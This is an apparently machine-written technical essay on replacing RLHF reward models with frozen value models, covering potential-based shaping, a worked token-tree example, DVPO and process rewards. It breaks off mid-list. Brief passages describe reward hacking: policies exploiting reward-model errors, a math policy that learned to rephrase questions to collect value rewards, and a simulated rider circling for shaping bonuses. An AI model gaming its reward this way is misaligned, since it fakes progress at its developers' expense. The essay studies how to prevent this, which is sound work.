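# Replacing a reward model with a frozen value model: when the policy's objective is preserved

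## Reward models, value models and what a swap can preserve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. A developer first trains a model to follow users' requests, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. The language model in the last step is called the policy because reinforcement learning treats each token (a word or a piece of one) as a choice. The reward model, r(x, y), takes a prompt x and a finished answer y and returns a single number.

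A value model predicts the score a complete answer will get from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Standard RLHF trains one alongside the policy and discards it when the run ends. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups instead trained the value model first, froze its weights, and used it to do some or all of the reward model's work during policy training. This swap saves a good deal of memory and time. It can also change what the policy learns to do, because "the value function" can mean several quantities, and a developer can use any of them at several points in the training loop.

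### From comparisons to a policy

The data for a reward model are comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical account of such choices, gives the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices likely, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. The network is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a number.

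This loss depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model has no natural zero. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the predicted choices, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt.

The loss also uses only the score at the last token, so a reward model needs separate training to score partial answers as a value model does. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether ordinary reward models could choose the better of two answers from only the first half of each. Across seven base models, they were right 48 to 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, compared with 84 to 94 per cent on the full answers.

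With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is the model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that π writes, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the coefficient β sets its price. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the usual reason for the penalty: it keeps answers plausible by the standards of the starting model and guards against degenerate text that happens to score well. The objective has a well-known exact solution,

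π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small β concentrates the policy on the top-scoring answers, while a large β keeps it close to the starting policy.

### The token tree

So far, each answer has been a single object with a single score. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, note that it is odd to learn the reward this way and then optimise it one token at a time. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the token-level process. A state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action appends the next token to the state. Every step has a reward of zero except the one that ends the answer, which has a reward of r(x, y), and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Appending tokens to two different partial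 answers can never lead to the same state, so each partial answer has exactly one path leading to it, and the states form a tree.

On this tree three functions do most of the work, each of them relative to some policy π:

- V(s) is the expected final score if π continues from the partial answer s.
- Q(s, a) is the expected final score if the next token is a and π continues after that.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the token a is than π's average choice at s.

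Because all rewards before the final score are zero and appending an action is deterministic, Q(s, a) equals V at the next state, or the final score if a ends the answer.

A small tree shows most of what can go right or wrong. It has one prompt and two-token answers, where the first token is A or B and the second is 0 or 1. The reward model scores A0 at 1, A1 at 0, and both B0 and B1 at 0.6. The reference policy chooses between the two options for each token with equal probability. So does the behaviour policy μ, which generated the answers used to train the value model. Rewards are not discounted.

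Under the coin-tossing policy, an answer that begins with A is equally likely to end at 1 or 0, so V(A) = 0.5. An answer that begins with B gets 0.6 whatever follows. The prompt's value is the average of the two. If the best possible policy finishes the answer instead, it always writes 0 after A.

| State | V under the behaviour policy | V under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | 0.55 | 1 |
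| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The better first token differs between the two columns. B has the higher advantage under the behaviour policy's values (+0.05, against −0.05 for A), but A has the higher advantage under the optimal policy's values (0, against −0.4 for B). The rewards are the same in both columns, and only the policy that finishes the answer differs.

Developers train value models in two main ways. They fit the output at every partial answer either to the score that the finished answer received (a Monte Carlo target) or to the model's own output one token later (a temporal-difference target). Either way, a model that fits well reproduces the column for V under μ, which is the average final score over the continuations in its training data. Nikulkov points out that the continuations in a fixed dataset come from whoever wrote the data, while those generated during training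 change with the policy. A value model fitted to answers generated by coin toss and then frozen will still return 0.5 for A after the policy has learned to write 0 next.

A third candidate is the soft value, the highest achievable value of the expected score from a partial answer minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. It therefore changes with β. In the tree, the soft value of A is close to 0.5 when β is very large, because the divergence penalty then keeps the policy close to the coin toss, and close to 1 when β is very small.

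One argument for the swap comes from *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose method, DVPO, replaces the critic with a frozen value model. The paper argues that rewards are largely independent of the policy, since an answer gets the same score whichever policy produced it, and that one value model can therefore serve many policies. The premise is true of the four scores at the ends of the tree, but not of V(A), which is 0.5 or 1 depending on which policy continues from A. Huang, Wang and colleagues evidently recognize this dependence, since their model also takes a sample of the policy's other answers as input. It remains unclear how well a sample of unrelated answers can identify what a policy will do after A.

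### What the critic does in PPO

Most early RLHF work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and most proposals for a swap modify this algorithm. PPO alternates between two phases. In the first, the current policy generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. In the second, the algorithm updates the policy and a value model called the critic.

The simplest policy update raises the log-probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's score. This update is in the right direction on average, but it is noisy. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 on a prompt where 0.9 is normal still has all its tokens reinforced. Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces this noise. Han and Hu go through the standard proof that a baseline which does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probabilities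 average to zero under the policy. PPO's critic, which is fitted by squared error to the current policy's returns, supplies a baseline for each position.

In the example, suppose the critic is exact and the coin-tossing policy writes A0, which scores 1. The first token gets credit 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and the second gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the policy had written A1, the credits would be −0.55 and −0.5. Averaged over both cases, the credit for A is −0.05, which is its advantage. A first token B always gets +0.05, and the token after it gets 0 because it doesn't affect the score. The early updates therefore make A less likely, but they also make 0 more likely after A. Once the policy writes 0 there more than 60 per cent of the time, A's advantage becomes positive. PPO keeps retraining the critic so that V describes the current policy.

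The policy update has one further part. Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip holds ρ within the stated limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. For a token with positive advantage, the objective stops rising once ρ passes 1 + ε, so a single batch gives no reason to move the policy further. This limit concerns the previous version of the policy and is separate from the KL penalty, which concerns the reference model. PPO usually charges the KL penalty token by token. Brown and colleagues show that without a discount this comes to the same total as charging it on whole answers. A policy that always writes A0 in the example departs from a coin toss twice, at log 2 each time, for a divergence of log 4, about 1.39. At β = 1 that is more than the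 answer is worth.

### Why freeze a value model, and where it can go

PPO in this form keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, critic, reward model and reference model. It trains the first two. *PS-PPO* (2026) lists the usual complaints, which are that this takes a lot of memory and compute and that the updates are sensitive to errors in the critic. Many developers responded by dropping the critic. They sample several answers to each prompt and use the group's average score as the baseline. The drawbacks are that every token in an answer receives the same credit and each prompt needs several answers.

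Freezing the value model reduces memory use and training time, because a frozen network needs no gradients or optimiser state. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared a frozen critic, serving as both reward and baseline, with ordinary PPO, in which the critic kept training and a program checked the answers. On matched batches, the frozen critic cut the time per training step from 582 to 421 seconds and peak memory by 9.4 gigabytes per GPU. Nikulkov used one network as both reward model and value model in PPO and reports 27 per cent less peak memory and 19 per cent less time per step, with answers of matching quality. Huang and colleagues report savings of 30 to 40 per cent in memory and 30 to 45 per cent in training time.

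These figures exclude the training needed to obtain a good value model. Li and colleagues first ran PPO for a full 800 steps, with roughly 0.56 million checked answers. The saving is real for someone who already has a critic from an earlier run or plans to reuse one several times, but it is less clear for a single run from scratch.

Another advantage of a value model is that it can give feedback on individual tokens and score an answer before it ends. Li and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which left about half of every batch unfinished, and used the value model to score the unfinished answers. Over 300 steps, the run took 264 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for ordinary PPO under the same cap, and its average validation accuracy was a point higher (47.6 against 46.6 per cent). The scores are less reliable early in an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same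 problem, the value model ranked the correct one higher about 84 per cent of the time after 4,096 tokens, but only 60 per cent after 1,024. Its feedback early in a long answer therefore mostly reflects how hard the problem is.

A frozen value model can enter training in four ways, and one model may serve in more than one of them.

- As the score of the finished answer. At the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the value model's output there is an estimate of r(x, y) itself. Li and colleagues take this output, correct it for length, and turn it into a plain 0 or 1.
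- As a per-token reward. The training loop pays the policy after every token, by an amount that it computes from V or Q. The choice of amount is delicate: Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage function of any policy keeps the optimal policy intact and that Q on its own can lose it.
- As the critic or the advantage. In the mild version the reward model stays and the frozen model only supplies the baseline. In the stronger version the reward model goes, and PPO takes its advantages directly from the frozen model, as in DVPO.
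- As a weight on next-token probabilities. Here one multiplies π_ref(a|s) by exp(Q(s, a)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. This can define a target for training, or it can steer generation with no policy training at all, though Huang and colleagues point out that steering makes every answer more expensive to produce.

### Three things a swap might preserve

The weakest requirement for such a swap to preserve the objective is that the best answer to each prompt stays the best. This is enough if there is no KL penalty and training reaches the optimum, because the policy will end up writing the best answer, A0, and the other scores will have no effect.

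Training rarely gets that far, so one may also want to preserve the ordering of all policies by expected reward. Keeping the ranking of answers is not enough to guarantee this. If the scores of B0 and B1 drop from 0.6 to 0.4, the ranking of the four answers stays the same, with A0 still best and A1 still worst. But a policy that writes A and then tosses a coin has an expected reward of 0.5 under either set of scores, while a policy that always writes B drops from 0.6 to 0.4, so the two policies change places. For a single prompt, the only score changes that preserve the ordering of all policies are multiplying all scores by the same positive number and adding a constant.

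The most demanding requirement is that the optimum under the KL penalty stays put, and here even multiplication does harm. Double every reward in the example. The best answer is unchanged, and so is the ordering of all policies. With β = 1, the exponential formula gives these probabilities for the optimal policy:

| Answer | Original reward | Optimum with original rewards | Optimum with doubled rewards |
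|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 1 | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| A1 | 0 | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| B0 | 0.6 | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| B1 | 0.6 | 24.7% | 22.1% |

The second policy's divergence from the reference model is 0.190, more than three times the first's 0.056. Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example, which changes the shape of the reward rather than its scale. They consider two answers that would beat some reference answer 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. With ordinary Bradley-Terry scores and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10. Measuring each score relative to the reference answer's and then applying log σ keeps the answers in the same order but reduces this factor to 1.01. They make this change deliberately, arguing that a learned reward model can hardly tell two such answers apart, and in their experiments it reduced the policy's exploitation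 of reward-model errors. A swap that changes the penalised optimum is therefore not always bad, but the developer should know about the change.

Solving the exponential formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. At a given β, two sets of scores therefore meet the last requirement, a shared optimum, only if they differ by such constants, in which case they also agree on the best answers and on the ordering of policies. If the scores differ only by a positive scale factor, multiplying β by the same factor restores the original policy exactly. Li and colleagues apply no KL penalty, so uniformly rescaling the reward would not change their optimum.

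## Turning the value model into per-token rewards

When a training loop uses a value model to reward the policy after every token, the policy may learn to collect these rewards at the expense of the final score. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the single family of added rewards that never changes which policies are optimal. They also traced some well-known failures of earlier reward designs to rewards outside this family.

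### The shaping theorem

A potential is any function Φ that gives each state a number. The discount γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, and it equals 1 in the running example. Potential-based shaping adds the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, adding F preserves the set of optimal policies for every Φ. Conversely, any extra reward that preserves the set of optimal policies in every environment and under every original reward has this form for some Φ.

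To prove that shaping is safe, add up the extra payments over an answer that runs from the prompt s₀ through the partial answers s₁, s₂ and so on to the finished answer s_T:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because each potential between the two ends is added at one step and subtracted at the next, leaving only the end terms. Φ(s₀) depends only on the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose. If the other end term is zero, the reward for every answer to that prompt shifts by the same amount, and so does every policy's expected reward. This preserves the ordering of policies and the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

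The same sum, taken from a partial answer s onwards, is −Φ(s). The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove, by induction backwards from the last step, that shaping lowers both V(s) and Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every policy. The advantage therefore doesn't change, and a policy that fell short of the optimum before shaping falls short by the same amount afterwards. The notes credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, long before Ng and colleagues.

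Conversely, on the token tree, any extra reward F that preserves the best answer under every reward model must be a difference of potentials. Suppose F gives one completion σ of a partial answer s a total of d more than another completion τ, where d > 0. A reward model could score τ higher than σ by d/2 and score every other answer too low for F to make it the best. The best answer under that reward model is τ, but σ scores d/2 higher than τ once F is added. F must therefore give the same total, c(s), to every completion of s, so the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is c(s) − c(s′). If we define Φ(s) = −c(s), with Φ = 0 at finished answers, this equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

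Ng and colleagues proved the converse for the case where nothing is known about how the environment responds to actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from a weaker assumption. Its result covers endless, discounted processes and requires only that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Text meets this requirement because different tokens always produce different partial answers.

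The converse applies to an F that has to work for every reward. For one particular reward, an F that doesn't come from a potential can also preserve the optimum. In the example, a bonus of 0.3 for writing A raises A0 to 1.3 and leaves it the best answer. But if the reward model had scored the B answers at 1.2, the same bonus would have moved the optimum from B to A0. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that bonuses that preserve the optimum without coming from a potential exist in any non-trivial environment. Its method checks each bonus against learned estimates of the values with and without it, and corrects the bonus when it would change the preferred action. This requires good estimates, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the optimum however inaccurate the potential is.

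### The end of the answer

In an endless discounted process with a bounded potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Text ends after a finite number of tokens, so the term remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example of the harm this can do. An agent chooses between two final states, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. The potential is 1,000 at the first, 10 at the second and 0 where the agent chooses. With shaping, the first state yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Omitting the shaping reward on the last step doesn't fix the problem, since the same gap in potential could occur one step earlier. Grześ instead sets Φ to zero wherever an episode ends, so the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

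Without discounting, this condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The potential of finished answers can be any number c that depends only on the prompt, because every answer to that prompt then gains the same amount. With discounting, c becomes γᵀc, which varies with the length of the answer, so c must be zero.

The leftover term is easy to overlook. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's scores of an agent's progress as the potential, and prove that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the optimal policy. Their proof assumes an endless process, but they checked the result on one that ends after two steps. It had three states and a discount of 0.9, and the same policy was optimal under all four potentials they tried, including one 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards. When they set the potential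 to 1 everywhere, the optimal value fell from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. This leftover didn't change the optimal policy because the process has only one final state. A language model has a different final state for every answer it can write, so the leftover becomes part of the score.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the rule also covers episodes that the trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps. Language-model training limits the number of tokens in this way. If the limit in the example were one token and the potential stayed at the coin-tossing value, A would end with −0.05 and B with 0.05, and the policy would learn to write B. A developer who leaves the value model's output in place at the cut-off is treating an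 unfinished answer as if it deserved its expected score, and may do so by accident. Li and colleagues did this deliberately for their truncated answers.

### Dropping the reward model

So far, the shaping rewards are added to the original reward. *Reward Shaping* states the theorem in a form that shows how to remove the original reward. The potential of a finished answer can be nonzero, as long as we subtract it from the final reward. The reward for each step is then Φ(next) − Φ(present), and the reward at the end of the answer is r(x, y) − Φ(x, y).

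Now let Φ be the value model V, and suppose that V scores every finished answer exactly as the reward model did. The payment at the end is r − r = 0, so the reward model has nothing left to do. What remains is a series of value differences, and they add up to

r(x, y) − V(x).

In the running example, with the values of the coin-tossing behaviour policy and V = 0.55 at the prompt, the payments are as follows.

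| Answer | First token | Second token | Total | Reward minus 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A1 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| B0 or B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The optimal policy still writes A0, even though the reward for its first token is negative. A training loop that treats these numbers as rewards adds later rewards to each token's own, so the 0.50 for writing 0 outweighs the 0.05 lost on A.

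Errors in the values of partial answers cancel when the per-token rewards are added up. If the value model had put V(A) at −7, the first token of A0 would get a reward of −7.55 and the second a reward of 8, and the total would still be 0.45. So it doesn't matter here that a frozen model's V(A) goes out of date as the policy improves. An error in the value of a finished answer does change the total, and is harmless only when it is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the model scored B1 at 1.1 instead of 0.6, for example, B1 would total 0.55 and overtake A0. Whether the swap preserves the optimum therefore depends only on how well the value model reproduces the reward model's scores at the last token.

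The first token's reward also needs care. Some versions of shaping use a potential that depends on both the state and the action, and give a reward of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the leftover term then depends on the action, so the agent has to add it back before choosing. Taking differences between successive Q values causes this problem, because the first difference only arrives with the second token. With the optimal policy's values, A0 would receive 1 − 1 = 0 and B0 would receive 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the rewards would not favor starting with A.

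Freezing the value model makes the cancellation easy to guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) considers using a model that predicts an answer's remaining length as a potential, and lists a fixed potential among the conditions for invariance. Each partial answer's potential must have the same value when it is added to the sum and when it is subtracted, and an update in the middle of an answer would break that. Updates between batches do less harm. If one version of the model scores the whole answer, the partial answers' values still cancel, and only the scores of finished answers must stay the same across versions. Combining updates with an action-dependent potential is riskier. Behboudian and colleagues examined an earlier method that learned such a potential during training and whose designers had claimed invariance. They found a flaw in the proof and showed, in theory and in experiments,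 that the agent could settle on a suboptimal policy.

### The performance difference lemma

When V is the value function of a policy μ, each difference V(next) − V(present) is the advantage of the token under μ. Write J for a policy's expected final score. Averaging the telescoped total over the answers that another policy π writes gives

E_π[Σ A^μ(s_t, a_t)] = J(π) − J(μ).

This is the performance difference lemma, which researchers usually credit to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. It holds for any two policies, however different. In the example, a policy that always writes B collects 0.05, and its expected score of 0.6 is 0.05 above the coin-tosser's 0.55. A policy that writes A and then tosses a coin collects −0.05 and has an expected score of 0.5.

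The average on the left runs over partial answers that π itself reaches. Suppose two policies would both write 0 after A, but one always starts with A and the other always starts with B. If a trainer evaluates them on partial answers that the coin-tosser wrote, half of those are A, where writing 0 has an advantage of 0.5, and half are B, where the second token has no effect. Both policies therefore get 0.25 for the second token. Adding the first token brings the policy that starts with A to 0.20 and the one that starts with B to 0.30, although their true gains over the coin-tosser are 0.45 and 0.05. The lemma supports using value differences as rewards on the policy's own answers, but gives less support to using frozen values directly as advantages.

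### Raw sums, double counting and discounts

Several designs resemble value differences but have different optima. The table compares the total reward each one gives. Its last column assumes the policy can add a third token to a B answer without changing the score of 0.6.

| What the training loop pays | A0 | A1 | B0 or B1 | Three-token B answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
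| Value differences | 0.45 | −0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Raw value after each token | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Final score plus value differences | 1.45 | −0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Value differences, capped at 0.05 either way | 0 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Using the raw value after each token as the reward favours longer answers. A0 still beats the two-token B answers, 1.5 to 1.2, but a third token would add another 0.6 to a B answer and put it ahead. Each further token would widen the gap. The same sum is behind the result of Jia and colleagues that using Q alone as the reward can fail to preserve the optimal policy, since Q(s, a) is the value after the token. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that a language model writes for other agents, where a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

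In the classic bicycle example, rewarding progress towards a goal can make riding in circles better than arriving. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a version with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal, where an extra 3 for every move in the right direction has this effect. Randløv and Alstrøm saw the same problem in a 1998 experiment, when their simulated rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Potentials that rise by 3 per position towards the goal fix the problem, because a move back subtracts the 3 that a move forward added. A text policy can't return to an earlier partial answer, but it can pad the answer it has, and the padding adds no reward when the rewards are value differences.

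If the developer keeps the reward model and also uses the value model to score the finished answer, the reward is counted twice and the total is 2r(x, y) − 0.55. As with any doubling of the reward, this preserves the ordering of policies but moves the optimum under a KL penalty, unless the developer removes one of the two scores or doubles β as well. Keeping both scores does dilute the value model's mistakes. Overrating B1 by more than 0.4 makes it the best answer when only value differences are used, but the error has to exceed 0.8 when the true reward is added.

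Discounting changes the objective even without shaping. With a discount of γ = 0.95 per token, a reward on the last token is multiplied by 0.95⁴, or 0.815, in a 5-token answer and by 0.95⁹, or 0.630, in a 10-token answer. If the short answer is worth 0.8 and the long one 1, their discounted values are 0.65 and 0.63, so the short answer ranks higher. Shaping with the same discount preserves this new ranking and does not restore the original. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses discounted shaping safely because all its episodes have the same number of turns, so the discount shrinks every final score by the same factor. Text answers vary in length, so γ should be 1 unless the developer wants to favor shorter answers.

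A further problem arises when the discount appears in the shaping term but not in the return. The shaping term then adds each potential at 95 per cent of its value and subtracts it in full at the next token, so the policy loses 5 per cent of V at every partial answer it passes through, or 0.04 per token where V is 0.8. Over a few hundred tokens, this loss would outweigh any difference in the final scores.

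Trainers often clip rewards to keep updates stable, but clipping each token's reward can change the sum, as the last row of the table shows. A cap of 0.05 leaves the small loss on A unchanged but removes most of the gain on the 0 that follows it, so A0 drops below B. Normalising each token's reward can do similar damage. If the trainer subtracts the batch's average per-token reward from every token's reward, it adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each token the policy writes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists reward normalisation, replay buffers and bootstrapped critics among the parts of a modern training pipeline under which an invariance guarantee has to hold. Clipping or normalising the whole answer's total reward is a separate matter, because the partial answers' values have already cancelled by then.

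### Experiments with process rewards

In research on training models to do mathematics, a process reward model is one that scores each step of a solution. Many of these models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed if some policy continues from the current step, so they are value models. A step is usually a line of text rather than a token, but the telescoping works for steps of any size.

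The most detailed experiments here come from Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*. They report that earlier attempts to use such models as rewards had improved on final-answer rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent. Their own method rewards progress, which is how much a step changes the success rate of a second policy, the prover. To train the model, they sampled solutions from the prover, restarted it many times from each intermediate step, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They then froze the model and trained Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on problems from the MATH benchmark, comparing both rewards together against the final-answer reward alone.

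The combined reward gave more than 6 per cent higher accuracy and reached a given accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. With up to 128 attempts at a problem, the smaller policy's chance of getting at least one right also rose by more than 7 per cent. The policies overtook their provers within a few training steps, but the frozen model still helped after that. The best prover for both policies was the smaller one.

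The reward is a value difference, but the theorem doesn't directly cover the result. Suppose Setlur and colleagues had added α times the prover's advantage to each step's reward and summed over the solution. The total would have been (1 + α) times the final-answer reward, minus a constant for each problem. That is the original objective on a larger scale. Their update instead weights each step by

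Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a),

where π is the policy in training and μ the prover. A step gets the prover's advantage for itself but not for the steps after it, so nothing telescopes.

In the running example, let the coin-tosser be the prover, and suppose the policy has already learned always to write 0 after A. The weight on A is 1 − 0.05α and the weight on B is 0.6 + 0.05α. For α above 4, B gets the larger weight, and the policy moves away from the best answer. Below 4, the method still finds A0. This is compatible with the theory of Setlur and colleagues, who derive a lower bound on the improvement from one update. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the policy's possible steps and falls when they point the opposite way from the policy's own. They measured accuracy against the correct final answers, so the gains are in the original objective, but they depend on the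 choice of prover and of α in a way that gains from pure shaping would not.

Two further findings fit the theorem. First, if the prover is the policy itself, the weight becomes (1 + α)Q^π(s, a) − αV^π(s). The last term is the same for every step the policy could take from s, so it acts as a baseline, and the average update equals the one from final-answer rewards up to a scale factor. Second, when Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with raw Q values from a strong prover, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover can solve the problem from almost anywhere, so each restatement earned close to the maximum reward. Rewarding the change in value instead would have given each restatement close to zero.

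In one special case, raw values (Q) and differences (the advantage) give identical updates. In their formal analysis, Setlur and colleagues update the policy with exact values for every possible step from a state, so V(s) cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Raw values cause problems when a trainer sums them along an answer or compares steps taken from different states.

A toy experiment shows why the choice of prover matters. Setlur and colleagues trained a small network to write 10-token sequences containing a hidden 5-token pattern, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With exact prover advantages added at α = 1, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy in 350 updates, and they reported a tenfold gain in sample efficiency. Only provers of intermediate strength produced the gain. A weak prover almost never completes the pattern and a very strong one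 almost always does, so in both cases the advantages are near zero and provide little signal.

Work from 2026 mostly adopts the difference form, with varying attention to the conditions:

- *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal reward for computer-checked proofs that adds differences of f(V) to the final result, where f is any increasing function. The payment is positive on valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The paper offers this as a picture of good step-by-step credit and claims no guarantee from it. If f(V) isn't zero at the end, the result counts twice, but with only two possible results, success and failure, this merely changes the scale.
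- *SHAPE* (2026) builds advantages for reasoning models from differences in estimated potential, with a discount that depends on length. The sum telescopes only if the return carries the same varying discount. Otherwise the discount acts as a preference about length, which may be welcome but isn't invariance.
- *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) learns a shaping function across many tasks and adds it to an ordinary reward model. The reward model stays, so the learned potential has to be zero at finished answers.

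### Learning speed

Invariance concerns only the policy that successful training reaches, so a method can satisfy it and still learn slowly or not at all. Exact shaping changes little for a language model. The value differences from a given token to the end of the answer telescope to r(x, y) − V(s), where s is the partial answer before that token. A trainer that sums all later rewards therefore in effect subtracts the baseline V(s) from the final score. PPO with an exact critic computes the same credit from the final score alone. The per-token rewards add no information about which answers are good and help only by reducing noise.

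A bad baseline adds noise. With V(A) at −7, the credit for the second token is 8 in A0 and 7 in A1. Both credits are positive, so each update makes the sampled token more likely, and it takes many samples for the difference of 1 to show. The optimum is unchanged, but a training run of realistic length might not reach it. So a frozen value model's accuracy at partial answers doesn't affect the objective, but it does affect how much training the policy needs.

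Results from outside language modelling support this. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several learning algorithms that keep a table of Q values, shaping produces the same updates as starting the table at the potential, so a good potential acts as a good first guess at the Q values. Klassen notes that if the potential Φ is the optimal value function, every optimal action has a shaped value of zero, which ought to make learning easy.

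Müller and Kudenko tested this case on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Even with the optimal value function as the potential, learning can fail if the initial Q values don't suit it. When all Q values started at 1 or at −1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 steps. With initial values of zero, it converged fast but took much longer to become stable.

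Forbes and colleagues found a similar gap in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. They tested three methods that convert such a bonus into a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. None beat an agent that received the unconverted bonus, which has no such guarantee. One method gives the agent the bonus throughout an episode and subtracts all of it on the last step. This corrects the total, but long after the actions that earned the bonus. A language model trained on value differences has a milder version of this problem, because each value added to the reward is subtracted on the next step, provided the trainer sums rewards far enough ahead to include the subtraction.

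## Using a frozen value model in place of the critic

When a trainer sums value differences over an answer, the values of partial answers cancel, so the optimum does not change. Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, instead has PPO use a frozen value as the advantage of a single token and ignore what comes later, so the values do not cancel.

### How DVPO trains and uses its value model

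The value model in DVPO is a network Q_φ(τ, s, a), where τ stands for the sample of the policy's other answers that the network takes as input. An earlier version of the DVPO paper, *Lean and Mean* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the training target for each token in the dataset:

G_t = r(s_t, a_t) + γ · Q_φ(τ, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).

Training minimises the squared difference between Q_φ and the target, with γ = 1. At the last token, the target is the answer's score. The scores can come from an existing reward model or directly from the preference data, with +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one.

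This is a temporal-difference target, where a_{t+1} is the next token in the dataset, which may not be the best one available. DVPO's model therefore estimates Q for the behaviour policy μ, so in the running example its estimate for A is 0.5 rather than 1.

The trainer then freezes the network. During policy training, the policy writes answers, the frozen network gives every token a Q value, and the trainer normalises these values over the batch:

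Â_t = (Q_φ(τ, s_t, a_t) − batch mean) / batch standard deviation.

This number goes into PPO's clipped objective as the advantage. The trainer subtracts one mean for the whole batch instead of a separate value for each state, so the result isn't the usual advantage, Q minus V. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, since any constant averages out, but it adds noise because the tokens in an answer to an easy prompt tend to all come out positive, and those in an answer to a hard prompt all negative.

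### The equivalence lemma

Huang and colleagues justify the swap by claiming that pretraining a value model carries the same information as training a reward model and then a critic. Their argument is that no new human judgements arrive during policy training, so either model is a fixed source of supervision. Lemma 3.1 of their paper (a theorem in the earlier version) makes this precise. It assumes that:

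- the reward model is within ε_R of the true reward on the offline data;
- the value model is within ε_Q of Q^π, the action values of the policy π, on the same data;
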